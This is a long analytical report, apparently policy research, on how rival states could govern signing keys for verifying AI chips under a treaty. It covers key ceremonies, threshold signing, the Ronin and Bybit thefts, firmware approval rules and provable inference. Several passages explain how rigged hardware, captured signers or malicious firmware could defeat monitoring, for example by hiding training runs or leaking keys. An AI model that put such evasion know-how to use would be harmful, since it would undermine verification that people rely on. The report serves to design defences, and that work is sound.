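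The old key still needs protection. ICANN plans to revoke it on 11 January 2027, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* schedules its deletion for April. Some resolvers may still trust it even then. In July 2026, about 3.5 per cent of the resolvers that report their keys still listed the first root key, which ICANN had revoked in 2019.

### What the witnesses can't see

A ceremony is good evidence that particular people followed a published script on a particular day, but it can't settle some of the questions that matter most to a Verifier.

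| Question | Why watching doesn't answer it | Available remedy | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the HSM honest? | A rigged one can produce valid signatures | Require signatures from two HSMs by different makers | Both could have the same flaw |
| Did the input deserve a signature? | A matching hash shows only that it is the right file | Have both sides review the source and rebuild the file beforehand | Reviewers can miss a hidden flaw |
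| Did someone copy the key earlier? | The cameras can't show what happened elsewhere | Create the key before witnesses, count the backups and replace it regularly | A copy works until devices stop trusting the key |

**The HSM.** In 2017 researchers found that chips from the German maker Infineon had been creating weak keys for about five years. An attacker could work out the secret key from the public one. The chips had passed formal security certification, and about 750,000 Estonian identity cards contained them. Nobody watching such a chip create a key would have noticed anything wrong.

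The root zone also depends heavily on one manufacturer. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) says that IANA has installed HSMs from Thales for the new root key. Wessels (2025), in *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update*, announced that Verisign would also use Thales because its previous supplier was ending support. A flaw in Thales's products could therefore affect both organisations' keys. Few companies make suitable devices. IANA's policy used to require level 4 certification under an older American standard. It now also accepts level 3 under the newer one, which gave IANA more vendors to choose from.

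The type of signature affects how easily a rigged HSM could leak information through the signatures it produces. The root key uses RSA, in a form that allows only one valid signature for each input, so an HSM can't hide information in the signature. ICANN plans to create a key in 2027 that uses another method, ECDSA, which needs a fresh secret number for every signature. A rigged HSM could choose those numbers so that its maker could calculate the key from the published signatures. ECDSA has technical advantages, including much shorter signatures, but rival states that distrust each other's HSMs might prefer a method that gives the HSM no such choice.

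Witnesses at a root-zone key ceremony have an unusually easy input file to check. The signing program displays the file's few keys and dates, and each public key comes with proof that the sender, Verisign, holds the matching private key. The witnesses still can't tell whether Verisign has guarded those private keys well. If the ceremony were for signing AI chip firmware, they would see only a hash on a shared screen. Each side should therefore bring its own hash, computed at home from a file its engineers built from the reviewed source.

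ICANN routinely copies the key, because it would otherwise lose it if a facility burned down. Under IANA's policy, two encrypted backups go to each facility in sealed bags, and if anyone loses track of one on the way, the key inside must never be used. This rule works for a new key, which ICANN can easily replace, but it helps less against a copy that staff make secretly in a later year. A further remedy would be to publicly log everything the key signs and program devices to reject any file that isn't in the log. A thief could still sign a file, but it would have to appear in the public log before those devices accepted it.

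### When the witnesses represent rival governments

IANA judges its officers' independence by who employs them. For a treaty, their governments would matter more, and a quorum of three out of seven would fail because if two states filled the seven places, one would have at least four and could reach the quorum alone. Giving each state four officers and requiring five for a quorum would be only slightly better, since either state would need to recruit just one of the other's officers. If each side had its own quorum, such as three of its four officers, a state would have to recruit three of the other's officers.

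**The room and the HSM.** ICANN's two facilities are in California and Virginia, so American courts have authority over the rooms and the people who run them. China could hardly accept that for a key that controls what its data centres run, and the United States would not accept a room in Beijing. They could compromise on a neutral country, though Switzerland's behaviour over Crypto AG is a reason for caution. If the states had to share one HSM, they could buy a batch from a maker that neither controls and pick one at random, as arms inspectors do with their instruments.

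It seems better to have two rooms. Each state would use its own HSM, staff and key, and devices would accept only files with both signatures. A rigged HSM would then endanger only one of the two signatures. The foreign witnesses would also matter less, since each ceremony would mainly protect a state from its own insiders. The idea of spreading the root key among several organisations is not new. In 2008 the US government considered an option, set out in *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, under which several operators would each have held a share of it. It chose a single holder instead. (The present quorum unlocks a complete key inside one HSM, whereas threshold signing never puts the key together.)

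Crypto officers can already halt a root ceremony by leaving, because IANA requires a quorum to be present for as long as the HSM is active. Four attended in April 2025, so any two could have stopped it. Under separate quorums, either state could stop every ceremony, and a Prover could use this to block an update that fixes a vulnerability it was exploiting. Taking away the power to stop a ceremony would be worse, since a witness who saw something wrong couldn't intervene. A treaty could instead make stopping less disruptive for both sides. ICANN can tolerate a postponed ceremony because it already holds weeks of signatures and has reserved the following day. If chips needed regular licences, the states could likewise issue them well ahead, so that a dispute over one signature would not shut down lawful data centres.

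Key ceremonies may be too slow for urgent patches. IANA has to be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice, but attackers may exploit a newly discovered flaw within hours. Urgency also makes it easier to hide a malicious change in a patch, because reviewers are under pressure to approve it quickly. And showing the patch to a rival reveals the flaw while millions of chips still have it.

The back-out sets signed in August 2026 suggest a partial answer. The two states could review and sign some emergency firmware in advance, such as a version that switches off the network features attackers are most likely to target. Using it would require no new code or ceremony. This would not help with a flaw in a part the chips need. For those cases, the states could sign a hastily reviewed patch that expires after three weeks, as a root-zone signature does, and finish the review in the meantime. This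 would work only if the Prover could not turn back the chip's clock. Even then, the Verifier could not be sure for three weeks what the chips were running, so it would have to rely more on power meters and network taps until the review was finished.

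## What does threshold signing fix, and how has it failed?

During a root-key ceremony, the whole key is inside one HSM, so anyone who has rigged that device can bypass the quorum of crypto officers. *Threshold signing* removes this weakness by giving several people a share of the key each. A set number of them can produce a signature together without ever assembling the key. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a party with access to a whole key as a failure point for confidentiality, integrity and availability. That party can leak the key, misuse it or lose it.

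### Splitting the number 7

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the basic method for splitting a key in 1979. Suppose the key is 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Someone picks a random multiplier, say 3, and writes down the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 17)

where "mod 17" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The three holders each receive one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). The key is the value of the line at x = 0.

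The first and third holders can find the key together. The slope is (16 − 10)/(3 − 1) = 3, so the value at zero is 10 − 3 = 7. The first holder can't find it alone, because for every possible key from 0 to 16, exactly one line through her point has that value at zero. She learns nothing about the key from her share, however powerful her computer. A rule that needs three holders uses a parabola instead of a line, and in general a t-of-n rule uses a polynomial of degree t − 1. Real keys have more than 70 digits.

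Shamir's method works well for storing a key. But if two holders combine their shares on a computer to sign something, that computer has the whole key. Whoever controls the computer can copy the key and sign alone from then on, so the two-person requirement may protect the key only until its first use.

### Signing without rebuilding the key

Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify a way to avoid this for Schnorr signatures, a common type of public-key signature. Part of a Schnorr signature is the number

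z = r + c·s

where s is the secret key, r is a random number that the signer uses only once, and c comes from hashing the message together with some public values. The formula only multiplies and adds, and the holders can do both on their separate shares.

Each holder multiplies her share by a weight that depends on who is taking part. The first and third holders have shares of 10 and 16, and their weights are 10 and 8. Their weighted shares add up to 10·10 + 8·16 = 228, which leaves a remainder of 7, the key, when divided by 17. The holders don't have to add the weighted shares, and instead go through two rounds.

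1. Each holder picks random numbers and sends out *commitments*, public values that tie her to those numbers without revealing them.
2. A coordinator sends everyone the message and the full set of commitments. Each holder checks the message and computes her part of the signature. The coordinator then adds up the parts.

Suppose c is 5, the first holder's random number is 4 and the third holder's is 9. The first holder computes 4 + 5·10·10 = 504, which is 11 (mod 17). The third computes 9 + 5·8·16 = 649, which is 3. Their sum is 14. One person with the key 7 and the random number 13 would have computed 13 + 5·7 = 48, which is also 14. A chip that checks the signature therefore can't tell that two people made it. (In the real protocol each holder uses two random numbers and combines them in a way that depends on the message and the group. This prevents a forgery attack that worked on earlier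 schemes.)

The holders also need a safe way to get their shares. A *dealer* can create the key and hand out the shares, but everyone must then trust the dealer to choose good random numbers, keep the key confidential and delete it afterwards. A dealer who secretly keeps a copy is a human single point of failure.

*Distributed key generation* removes the need for a dealer. Each holder chooses her own line and gives every other holder one point on it. If the three lines are 2 + x, 1 + x and 4 + x, they add up to 7 + 3x, and the key is 7. The first holder adds the three values for her position, 3, 2 and 5, to get her share, 10. Nobody learns the key. The holders need further checks to catch anyone who hands out inconsistent points, and they would still want witnesses when they create the key.

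FROST remains secure against forgery even if the coordinator is corrupt, as long as fewer than t holders are, but a corrupt coordinator can stop the signing. So can any participating holder who sends a wrong number, although the others can work out who sent it and start again without her. If a holder uses a random number twice, others could calculate her share, so engineers have to make sure that a device restored from a backup doesn't repeat its old numbers. As with ECDSA, a rigged device could leak secrets through its choice of random numbers, but it would leak one share instead of the whole key.

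### One signature or several?

A simpler way to avoid having a complete key is for each person to sign with her own key and for the chip to require t valid signatures.

| | Separate signatures | HSM unlocked by several cards | Threshold signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the complete key? | There isn't one | In the HSM and its backups | Nowhere, if the holders created it jointly |
| What does a thief need? | t keys | The HSM and t cards, or a way to break the HSM | t shares |
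| Does the result show who approved? | Yes | No | No |
| What changes when a holder leaves? | The list of accepted keys on every chip | One card | The shares, but not the public key |

Rival states would probably value a record of who approved what. If someone releases firmware that hides training runs, separate signatures identify the people who signed it, while a FROST signature doesn't show which key holders took part. The holders could keep logs of who signed, but the Verifier would have to trust those logs.

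Threshold signing suits chips with fuse space for only one key hash better than separate signatures do. It also makes holders easier to replace when they retire or die during a long treaty, because with separate signatures each replacement means changing what the chips accept. An HSM in a guarded vault has an advantage too, because a remote hacker can't put a card into it. Hackers can reach shares on networked computers, so holders should keep each share in its own HSM.

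### Could a treaty use it yet?

FROST is a published specification but not a standard. Existing software that checks Ed25519 signatures, a widely used type, accepts some FROST signatures. A chip that checks RSA or ECDSA signatures would need a different threshold scheme.

NIST is gathering candidate threshold schemes. In its January 2026 call, it asked teams to present their plans before submitting full packages of specifications, code and test results. NIST says it received 26, 10 and 24 written proposals in the three preview rounds, with FROST in the first, and that the last talks took place on 13 October. Under Brandão and Peralta's original timetable, complete packages were due on 19 October and a first NIST report in about 2027, but NIST later said it would confirm the deadlines only after the talks. The report is supposed to describe the schemes and assess interest in further work,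 so any standard would come later.

Experts have not settled on one design. In January, *Fireblocks-3MI Plan for NIST Threshold Schnorr/EdDSA* (Makriyannis, 2026) announced a Schnorr scheme that takes three rounds instead of FROST's two. The next day, in *Fireblocks-3MI Plan for NIST Threshold ECDSA*, Makriyannis (2026) said he would argue that threshold ECDSA was mature enough for a single unified submission. At least five more ECDSA proposals arrived in the later proposal rounds.

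Quantum computers also complicate the choice, because a large enough one could break FROST, along with RSA and ECDSA. NIST plans to stop allowing its vulnerable signature standards by 2035, and monitoring equipment installed under a treaty in 2028 might still be running then. At least three of the proposals (Mithril, Quorus and TALUS) would split the key for ML-DSA, a NIST standard meant to resist quantum computers. A treaty body that had to choose today could reasonably use separate signatures, which work with any signature type, and leave threshold signing for later.

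### Forgery or blockage?

Forging a signature takes t corrupt holders and blocking one takes n − t + 1 missing holders, so for a given n, a higher t makes forgery harder but blocking easier. The table assumes that each holder independently has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt and a 5 per cent chance of being missing. Its last column adds a 2 per cent chance that someone deceives all the holders together. All these probabilities are invented.

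| Rule | Chance of forgery | Chance of blockage | Chance of forgery if all may be deceived together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 0.01 per cent | 14 per cent | 2.0 per cent |
| 2-of-3 | 0.7 per cent | 0.7 per cent | 2.7 per cent |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12 per cent | 0.12 per cent | 2.1 per cent |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003 per cent | 2.3 per cent | 2.0 per cent |

Requiring every holder to sign makes forgery very unlikely, but it also lets a single absence stop the work. Adding holders helps with both problems, as the step from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 shows. The blockage figures are slightly too low because a corrupt holder can also refuse to sign. Counting corrupt holders as well as absent ones raises the chance of blockage under 3-of-5 to 0.8 per cent.

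The last column adds a 2 per cent chance of common deception, which makes forgery 18 times as likely under 3-of-5 and leaves the four rules almost equally safe. Moving to 4-of-7 would lower the chance of forgery only from 2.1 to 2.0 per cent, whereas halving the chance of common deception would lower it to 1.1 per cent. A treaty body that already has five holders should therefore spend its money on making them harder to deceive together, rather than on finding two more.

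Such rules have failed at three organisations. Each required several people or machines to act together, though none used FROST. The cryptography worked as designed in all three cases.

### The cryptologists' election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main academic society for cryptography, ran its 2025 election on Helios, an electronic voting system that encrypts the ballots. Three trustees each held part of the key for decrypting the result, and all three had to take part. According to the association's announcement, reproduced in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025), this requirement stopped any two trustees from colluding to learn the outcome or read individual votes.

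One trustee then irretrievably lost his private key, which the announcement calls "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". Nobody could decrypt the result, so the association had to hold the election again. heise online's *WTF* remarks that these cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* names the trustee as Moti Yung, who helped invent methods for renewing key shares in the 1990s. Lack of expertise clearly didn't cause the loss, and a treaty body can't expect its own key custodians to be more expert than he is.

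Turner reports on the news site DIGIT that Yung resigned as trustee and that the association adopted a 2-of-3 rule and clearer written procedures for the rerun. With the invented 5 per cent figures, the 2-of-3 rule makes blockage about 20 times less likely and collusion 58 times more likely. It was probably still the right choice, because collusion among three respected colleagues was less likely than the loss of a key. Between rival states, the 5 per cent figure for corruption might be too low.

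The association could vote again, but if a treaty body lost a firmware-signing key in the same way, chips whose fuses recorded only that key could never accept another update.

### Ronin

Ronin is a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, that Sky Mavis built for its game Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a "bridge", which released funds only if five of nine computers called validators signed the withdrawal. If each validator had independently had a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance of a forged withdrawal would have been about 1 in 30,000.

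But Sky Mavis ran four of the nine itself. A fifth belonged to the Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's users. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, Sky Mavis asked the DAO for help with heavy traffic in November 2021. The DAO gave the company permission to sign some transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

In March 2022 attackers tricked one Sky Mavis employee, used that person's access to enter the company's systems and took over its four validators. The forgotten permission gave them the fifth signature. They stole 173,600 ether and $25.5 million in another digital currency, together worth more than $500 million. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea.

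In effect, one company could meet the five-of-nine threshold alone. Grouping the validators by employer, as in the search for shared people, would have shown that Sky Mavis held four of the five signatures needed. Finding the fifth would also have required a list of who could sign for whom, including temporary permissions.

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) says Sky Mavis had set the threshold at five because some validators lagged behind the rest, so the low threshold was partly meant to avoid blockage. After the theft, the company raised it to eight. That made forgery much harder, but any two missing validators could now stop withdrawals. If each validator were missing 5 per cent of the time, withdrawals would stop 7 per cent of the time. The company also blamed the small number of validators and planned to have more than 100 eventually. More validators would help only if different organisations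 ran them, because one hack of a company that runs 60 of 100 could compromise all 60.

The theft went unnoticed for six days, until a user complained that he couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. Ronin had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. A treaty body might wait much longer for such a complaint, because nobody loses anything they would miss when firmware leaves a training run out of the logs.

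### Bybit

Bybit, a large cryptocurrency exchange, kept much of its customers' ether in a wallet that needed signatures from at least three people, each with a key on a separate hardware device. The signers prepared and reviewed transactions on Safe{Wallet}, a website run by another organisation. On 21 February 2025 they approved what looked like a routine transfer, and Bybit lost about $1.5 billion, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

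The attackers had started with a software developer at Safe{Wallet}. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), quoting the organisation's findings, reports that the developer downloaded a malicious project on 4 February, probably after being tricked into it. The developer was one of very few staff with extensive access, which the attackers used to change the website's code.

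*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the altered code acted only when a Bybit signer was approving a transaction and did not affect other customers.

1. It saved a copy of the real transaction.
2. It sent a different transaction to the signer's hardware device.
3. Once the signer had approved, it put the real transaction back on the screen and kept the signature for the false one.

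The false transaction replaced the program that controlled the wallet with the attackers' own, and they then emptied the wallet. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* relays his account that everyone saw the correct address on the screen and that the website was genuine.

The hardware devices were a second source of information, but *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the signers approved without verifying the full details on them. This was not simply carelessness, because Rivas and colleagues show that a device would have displayed both transactions largely as unreadable data, with small differences. One difference was a setting that should have been 0 and was 1, but Bybit had legitimately approved a transaction with that setting at 1 in January.

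Bybit (2025) stressed that investigators had found no breach of its own systems, and the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) stressed that investigators had found no flaw in the wallet's contracts or the website's source code. Each had an interest in saying so, but both statements can be true. An auditor who examined Bybit's key custody and Safe's published code separately might have passed both.

The human single point of failure was a developer at a different organisation who held none of Bybit's keys. Thirty signers looking at the same website would probably have approved the transaction too. FROST wouldn't have prevented the theft either. Its coordinator supplies the message, and Connolly and colleagues recommend that holders check what they sign, so that they don't become "signing oracles for arbitrary messages", but leave each application to decide how to do so.

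Bybit and Ronin are better evidence about a treaty than most cases of leaked keys, because in both a state defeated a t-of-n rule. Its hackers targeted one person first and avoided the cryptography, as a Prover probably would. However, these were young companies in an industry that often puts speed before security, so their failures are weak evidence of how often a well-run treaty body would fail.

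### Keeping signers apart

A simple test of independence is to count how many holders share each thing they might have in common, such as an employer or a display. Under a t-of-n rule, one failure in something shared by t or more holders can lead to a forged signature, and one failure in something shared by n − t + 1 or more can block every signature. Under a 3-of-5 rule both limits are three, so no employer, device maker or display should serve more than two holders, which requires at least three of each.

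| What t holders share | What one failure could do | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Let one intruder or manager use enough keys | Ronin |
| Government | Let one secret order reach enough holders | Laws that compel secret help; none of these three cases |
| Signing device or software | Expose enough shares through one flaw | Infineon's weak keys |
| Display | Mislead enough people at once | Bybit |

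Sky Mavis only just passed this test, holding four validators under a rule that required five of nine to sign. A treaty should leave a margin of at least one holder and make every temporary permission expire automatically, so that nobody has to remember to revoke it. The case for separating jurisdictions rests on what governments can order their citizens to do. The treaty's negotiators should decide which states hold the shares.

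Separate displays are the most expensive item. A second screen showing the same website would not have helped Bybit. Each independent display needs its own software and, as in a joint key ceremony, a hash from the holder's own build of the firmware. Only n − t + 1 holders need one, because an attacker who controls the display shared by the rest can then mislead at most t − 1 people, too few to sign. That means three independent displays under 3-of-5 and one under 3-of-3.

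This will delay some legitimate updates. If a harmless setting makes one holder's build differ from the others, she ought to refuse to sign, and an urgent fix will wait while engineers find the reason. A treaty body under pressure will be tempted to let her copy the others' result. Rivas and colleagues suggest automatically checking transactions against fixed policies, since fatigue and embarrassment don't affect an automatic check. For firmware, a signing device could reject any file that changes the code for logging or attestation unless the holders had announced the change two weeks before. Somebody has to write that policy, though, so the holders' devices shouldn't all get it from the same person.

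**Replaceable shares.** Holders can renew their shares without changing the key. In the earlier example, they add a random line that is zero at x = 0, such as 5x. The new line is 7 + 8x, and the shares become 15, 6 and 14. The key is still 7, and chips still accept the same public key. A thief who stole the first holder's old share, 10, and later steals the third holder's new one, 14, would calculate a key of 8 instead of 7. Any t holders can also work together to replace a lost share, which the cryptologists' all-or-nothing rule made impossible. Brandão and Peralta require teams that submit threshold schemes to discuss such recovery mechanisms. However, t holders who secretly keep their old shares can still sign with them after a renewal.

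**Rehearsed recovery.** A holder may not notice that her share is missing until she needs it. Suppose each of five holders has a 5 per cent chance per year of losing a share. If nobody checks for three years, a 3-of-5 group has a 2.3 per cent chance of losing three or more shares, which would leave it permanently unable to sign. If the holders test every share once a year and replace the lost ones, the three-year chance falls to 0.35 per cent. Signing a harmless message is enough to show that a share works.

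The treaty body could test the holders much as planted altered seals test inspectors. It could occasionally send them a harmless file that doesn't match the reviewed source code, under a test key that no real chip accepts, and count how many approve it. If three out of five do, the body needs better displays or more time for checking before it relies on their signatures.

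## How could rival states divide these roles in an AI agreement?

Splitting a signing key among several people does not settle which governments those people should answer to. The most detailed answer so far is Aarne and Petrie's proposal for *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* (flexHEGs), which would put a second processor beside each AI chip. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the device consists of a *guarantee processor*, which monitors the AI chip's work and checks it against a set of rules, and a *secure enclosure*, which protects against tampering. The rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware, so whoever approves that firmware decides what the AI chips may do.

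### Who signs a new rule?

In the basic version, every member of a small group of approvers has to sign each update. The approvers would be major states or groups of states, and the factory would load their public keys into the guarantee processor during assembly.

Any approver can therefore veto a change. This protects each state from the others, but no rule can be stricter than the least worried approver will accept. Aarne and Petrie expect both this problem and the delays to get worse as the group grows, so they suggest that smaller states could share a seat.

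The alternative is a vote, in which an update needs k of n votes. As with key shares, blocking an update takes n − k + 1 votes. (Aarne and Petrie write n − k, which is one too few.) With ten votes and a threshold of seven, a state needs four votes for a veto. If two rivals each insist on a veto, they hold eight votes between them and can pass any update they agree on without the other parties. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand a veto, and therefore concentrate on consensus.

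The approvers in this scheme are states, but an officer with sole access to her country's key controls its vote. If updates require consensus, she can't get a bad rule through alone, but she can block every update or sign one that her government would have refused. Each state would therefore need to require a quorum of its own officers to use its key, as in a joint key ceremony.

Petrie and Aarne also mention that an update could change the rules for accepting later updates. This would let a treaty adapt, but a single malicious update, if accepted, could permanently remove an approver. They allow for different kinds of update to need different approvers. A change to the list of approvers should need everyone's signature and a waiting period.

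### What happens when the firmware expires?

A new rule achieves little if users can keep the old firmware. A state could also delay installing an update until its rivals had installed it, and would then be the only one able to break the new rule for a while. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose that each firmware version expire after a set period, perhaps one month at first and later three months, measured by a clock inside the device, and that a chip lock once its firmware has expired.

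This makes a veto much more powerful, because every chip stops if negotiators can't agree on the next version. A state that had secretly learned to bypass the device on its own chips could shut down everyone else's by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting some fraction of the approvers extend the life of the current version, but any fraction has a drawback.

If one signature is enough for an extension, a state could publicly agree to a stricter version and secretly extend the old one for some of its data centres. If an extension needs two of three approvers, any two can threaten to let the third's chips expire.

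One remedy for secret extensions is to have chips attest which version they are running, although a state could claim that any missing chips were lost in transit. Another is to keep each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and won't sign two conflicting versions. That would stop a dishonest official from approving both, but everyone would also have to trust the device's designers. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

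A *baseline ruleset* would make expiry less drastic. The chip would fall back on a fixed set of restrictive rules instead of locking. These rules would always allow small computations and could also let approved models keep answering requests, so a hospital would not lose its AI system because two governments had quarrelled. Aarne and Petrie compare the rules to a bill of rights and think they could make extensions unnecessary. But they expect the rules to be very hard to build into early devices, so a treaty would probably depend on extensions in its first years.

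Forced updates are unnecessary if the rules can only become looser, because users will willingly install updates that loosen them. But without forced updates, nobody could make a user install a security fix.

### Should the devices be able to stop a chip?

Aarne and Petrie propose limiting the power of the people who sign chips' operating licences. A chip would run with a licence from any one of several major states and stop only if all of them refused. One corrupt signer could then keep a violator's chips running, but could not shut down a lawful data centre.

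Baker and colleagues also consider requiring several parties to approve enforcement. In one variant, the Verifier can see the licences but cannot veto them. Nobody could then stop a data centre by bribing or threatening the Verifier's custodian, because the custodian would have no approval to withhold. However, the Verifier would have to respond to a suspicious licence in another way, such as by demanding an inspection.

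Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to compare agreements that only report violations with those that also prevent them. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, and cheating does not pay if

U · (1 − D) · W < 1

U is the value of winning an AI race, D is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and W is the chance that the first state to cheat wins. With U = 1.5 and D = 0.1, a state benefits from cheating only if W is above 0.74.

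Suppose a corrupt signer removes the restrictions on one state's chips while the other state's chips remain restricted. If this raises W from 0.6 to 0.8 (invented figures), the value of cheating rises from 0.81 to 1.08, and the agreement is no longer stable. Under an agreement that only provides for reporting, the other state can use its own unrestricted chips as soon as it discovers the violation, which keeps W closer to one half.

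Aarne and Petrie conclude that reporting agreements would probably be more stable, although if one collapsed, the resulting race could be sudden and dangerous. Their model is crude, and they concede that it assumes defeat by a rival is as bad as a catastrophe. But it suggests that the same corrupt signer would do more damage where devices can stop chips than where they only report.

### Two processors from two blocs

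Signatures offer no protection if a factory has built a flaw into the processor that checks them. For states that can't agree on a supplier, Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting two guarantee processors, with each bloc designing and making one to the same specification. The device would lock if their outputs differed, so a backdoor in one would be useless without a matching backdoor in the other. Countries outside both blocs could rely on the device if they believed the blocs would not collude. The security measures might then add 10 per cent to costs instead of 5.

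Both blocs would still have to trust the mechanism that compares the two outputs, because anyone who tampered with it could make it accept a mismatch. Aarne and Petrie's design therefore still needs a secure enclosure that both blocs trust, perhaps one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Both processors would also follow the same specification, so a loophole in its rules would not produce a mismatch. An engineer in either bloc could still lock devices by causing a mismatch, even though she could no longer make them report false results.

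Each bloc could instead build the enclosures for the other bloc's chips, which would give it an incentive to make them strong. This would not work for the processor, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licence mechanism and use that flaw to restrict its rival's chips.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya advises researchers to put little effort into chips that two rivals could both trust. In the paper's design, the Prover, the Verifier and a third party each supply a computer to be kept in the Prover's data centre. The three computers re-run the work on the same random sample of records, and a verdict leaves the room only if all three agree.

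The shared parts are simple optical components. A fibre splitter, which gives both sides a copy of the same signal, can be just two strands of glass fused together, so an inspector with a microscope can check it. Each side can then compare the outputs on its own equipment.

In this design, a rigged computer can leak one bit of secret information each time it deliberately causes a disagreement. Cankaya would set a limit on such faults and investigate any side whose machine exceeded it. The three machines also have to use different components and share little code. If all three used the same software library, its maintainer would be a single point of failure again.

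### Three approvers for one network tap

Suppose State A and State B have identical network taps in their data centres, and a neutral body reviews the firmware with them. The taps could accept an update signed by any two of the three, by all three, or by both states. Under the last rule, the neutral body's signature has no effect.

In the table, State A cheats by signing its own malicious update. Each of the other two states has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly signing it too, because of a bribe or a careless review. Each of the three misses the deadline for an urgent patch one time in ten. These figures are invented.

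| Situation | Any two | All three | Both rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A's malicious update gets through | 9.8 per cent | 0.25 per cent | 5 per cent |
| An urgent patch is late | 2.8 per cent | 27 per cent | 19 per cent |
| State A walks out | State B and the neutral body can still approve updates | No updates | No updates |
| State A controls the neutral body | State A can approve anything | State A still needs State B (5 per cent) | State A still needs State B (5 per cent) |
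| Signers who could each let the update through | State B's or the neutral body's | None | State B's |
| Signers who could each block a patch | None | Any of the three | Either rival's |

Letting any two approve is the quickest rule, but it depends heavily on the neutral body. If State A captured that body, it could hide its own training runs and alter the taps in State B's data centres to spy or fake a violation. After Crypto AG, neither state would readily assume that a neutral country's experts were beyond the reach of intelligence services.

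A walkout by State A matters less than it seems from the table. State B and the neutral body might go on signing updates, but the taps they most need are in State A's buildings, where State A can refuse to install them. The rule mainly determines whether taps in other member states keep getting updates.

The rows about signers assume that one person signs for each body, a weakness that requiring a quorum within each body would largely fix. A developer or an assembly technician could also defeat all three rules. If the developer hides a flaw that every reviewer misses, everyone will sign in good faith. If the technician loads State A's public key into all three slots, State A can approve anything alone. Inspectors can catch the technician by reading the stored keys in the taps they pick at random to dismantle.

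The treaty should probably set different rules for different acts. Both rivals would have to sign new firmware, while any two of the three parties could extend an approved version. With the figures above, an extension would be late 2.8 per cent of the time instead of 19 per cent. State A and a captured neutral body could keep a flawed version in use this way, so the treaty should limit the number of extensions. The neutral body would do more good by rebuilding each file from its source and publishing the hash than by adding a third signature. Urgent patches would still be slow, so the states would need something like the expiring patches described for joint ceremonies.

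### Which roles can an agreement do without?

Removing a role is safer than dividing it. Cankaya would build network taps from fixed circuits that only hash the traffic and that nobody can reprogram, so they need no firmware signer. The complicated analysis happens later, in the room with the three computers, where engineers can still change the software. But fixing a flaw in the taps means replacing them, which makes more work for the technicians.

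Re-running AI work takes powerful chips that neither side can fully inspect. Cankaya proposes that a small trusted computer send such a chip the inputs but not the result the Prover claims. A rigged chip could not simply copy that result, so its maker's staff would have much less power over the check. They might regain some of that power if the Prover could hide a hint in the inputs.

FlashProve could remove the need to trust attestation keys for claims that a particular model gave a particular answer. It produces a mathematical proof of such a claim without revealing the model. Anthropic introduced the prototype on 2 November in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports how it performed with Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model.

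1. The company publishes a *commitment*, a value that ties it to one exact model. This takes about 39 minutes, and each commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.
2. For an answer that somebody wants to check, a program generates a proof of about 19 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens (pieces of text).
3. The client checks the proof against the commitment, which takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one.

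No chip has to sign anything, so a stolen attestation key or a false certificate would not help someone trying to cheat. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on an AI verification workshop, adds that AI companies have their own reason to want such proofs, which help protect deployed models from insiders.

Producing the proofs takes far more computation than running the model normally. Pogorelec puts the overhead at about 72 times per GPU, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. But a Verifier can check a random sample, as inspectors do with chips. Proving 300 answers out of a million would add only about 2 per cent to the GPU time needed to generate all the answers. The Prover would have to commit to every answer before learning which ones the Verifier had chosen, as in Cankaya's scheme.

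A more serious limit is that the proofs cover only answers the Verifier knows about. A chip secretly training a model gives no answers to sample, so the Verifier still needs chip counts, taps and power meters. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that similar methods could verify training, but FlashProve does not verify it.

FlashProve still relies on people. Someone must record which commitment belongs to the permitted model, and if that person records the wrong one, every later proof will be valid for the wrong model. The evaluators who tested the model should therefore confirm the commitment themselves.

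Others have to audit the code. The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove the protocol's main properties, and wrote one checking program in Lean and a faster one in C++. Both gave the same result on every test proof. But Pogorelec explains that the technical paper, the Lean version and the running code might not match exactly, so somebody has to read the Lean statements. The program that generates the proofs has not been formally verified. A bug there should not make a sound checker accept a false proof, but it might reveal information about a secret model.

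It is better to depend on these auditors than on key holders, because auditors have no secret to leak. The code and specification are public, so each state can write its own checking program and any outsider might find an error, though a state that found one first would keep it quiet.

| Role | What could remove it | Who becomes more important |
|---|---|---|
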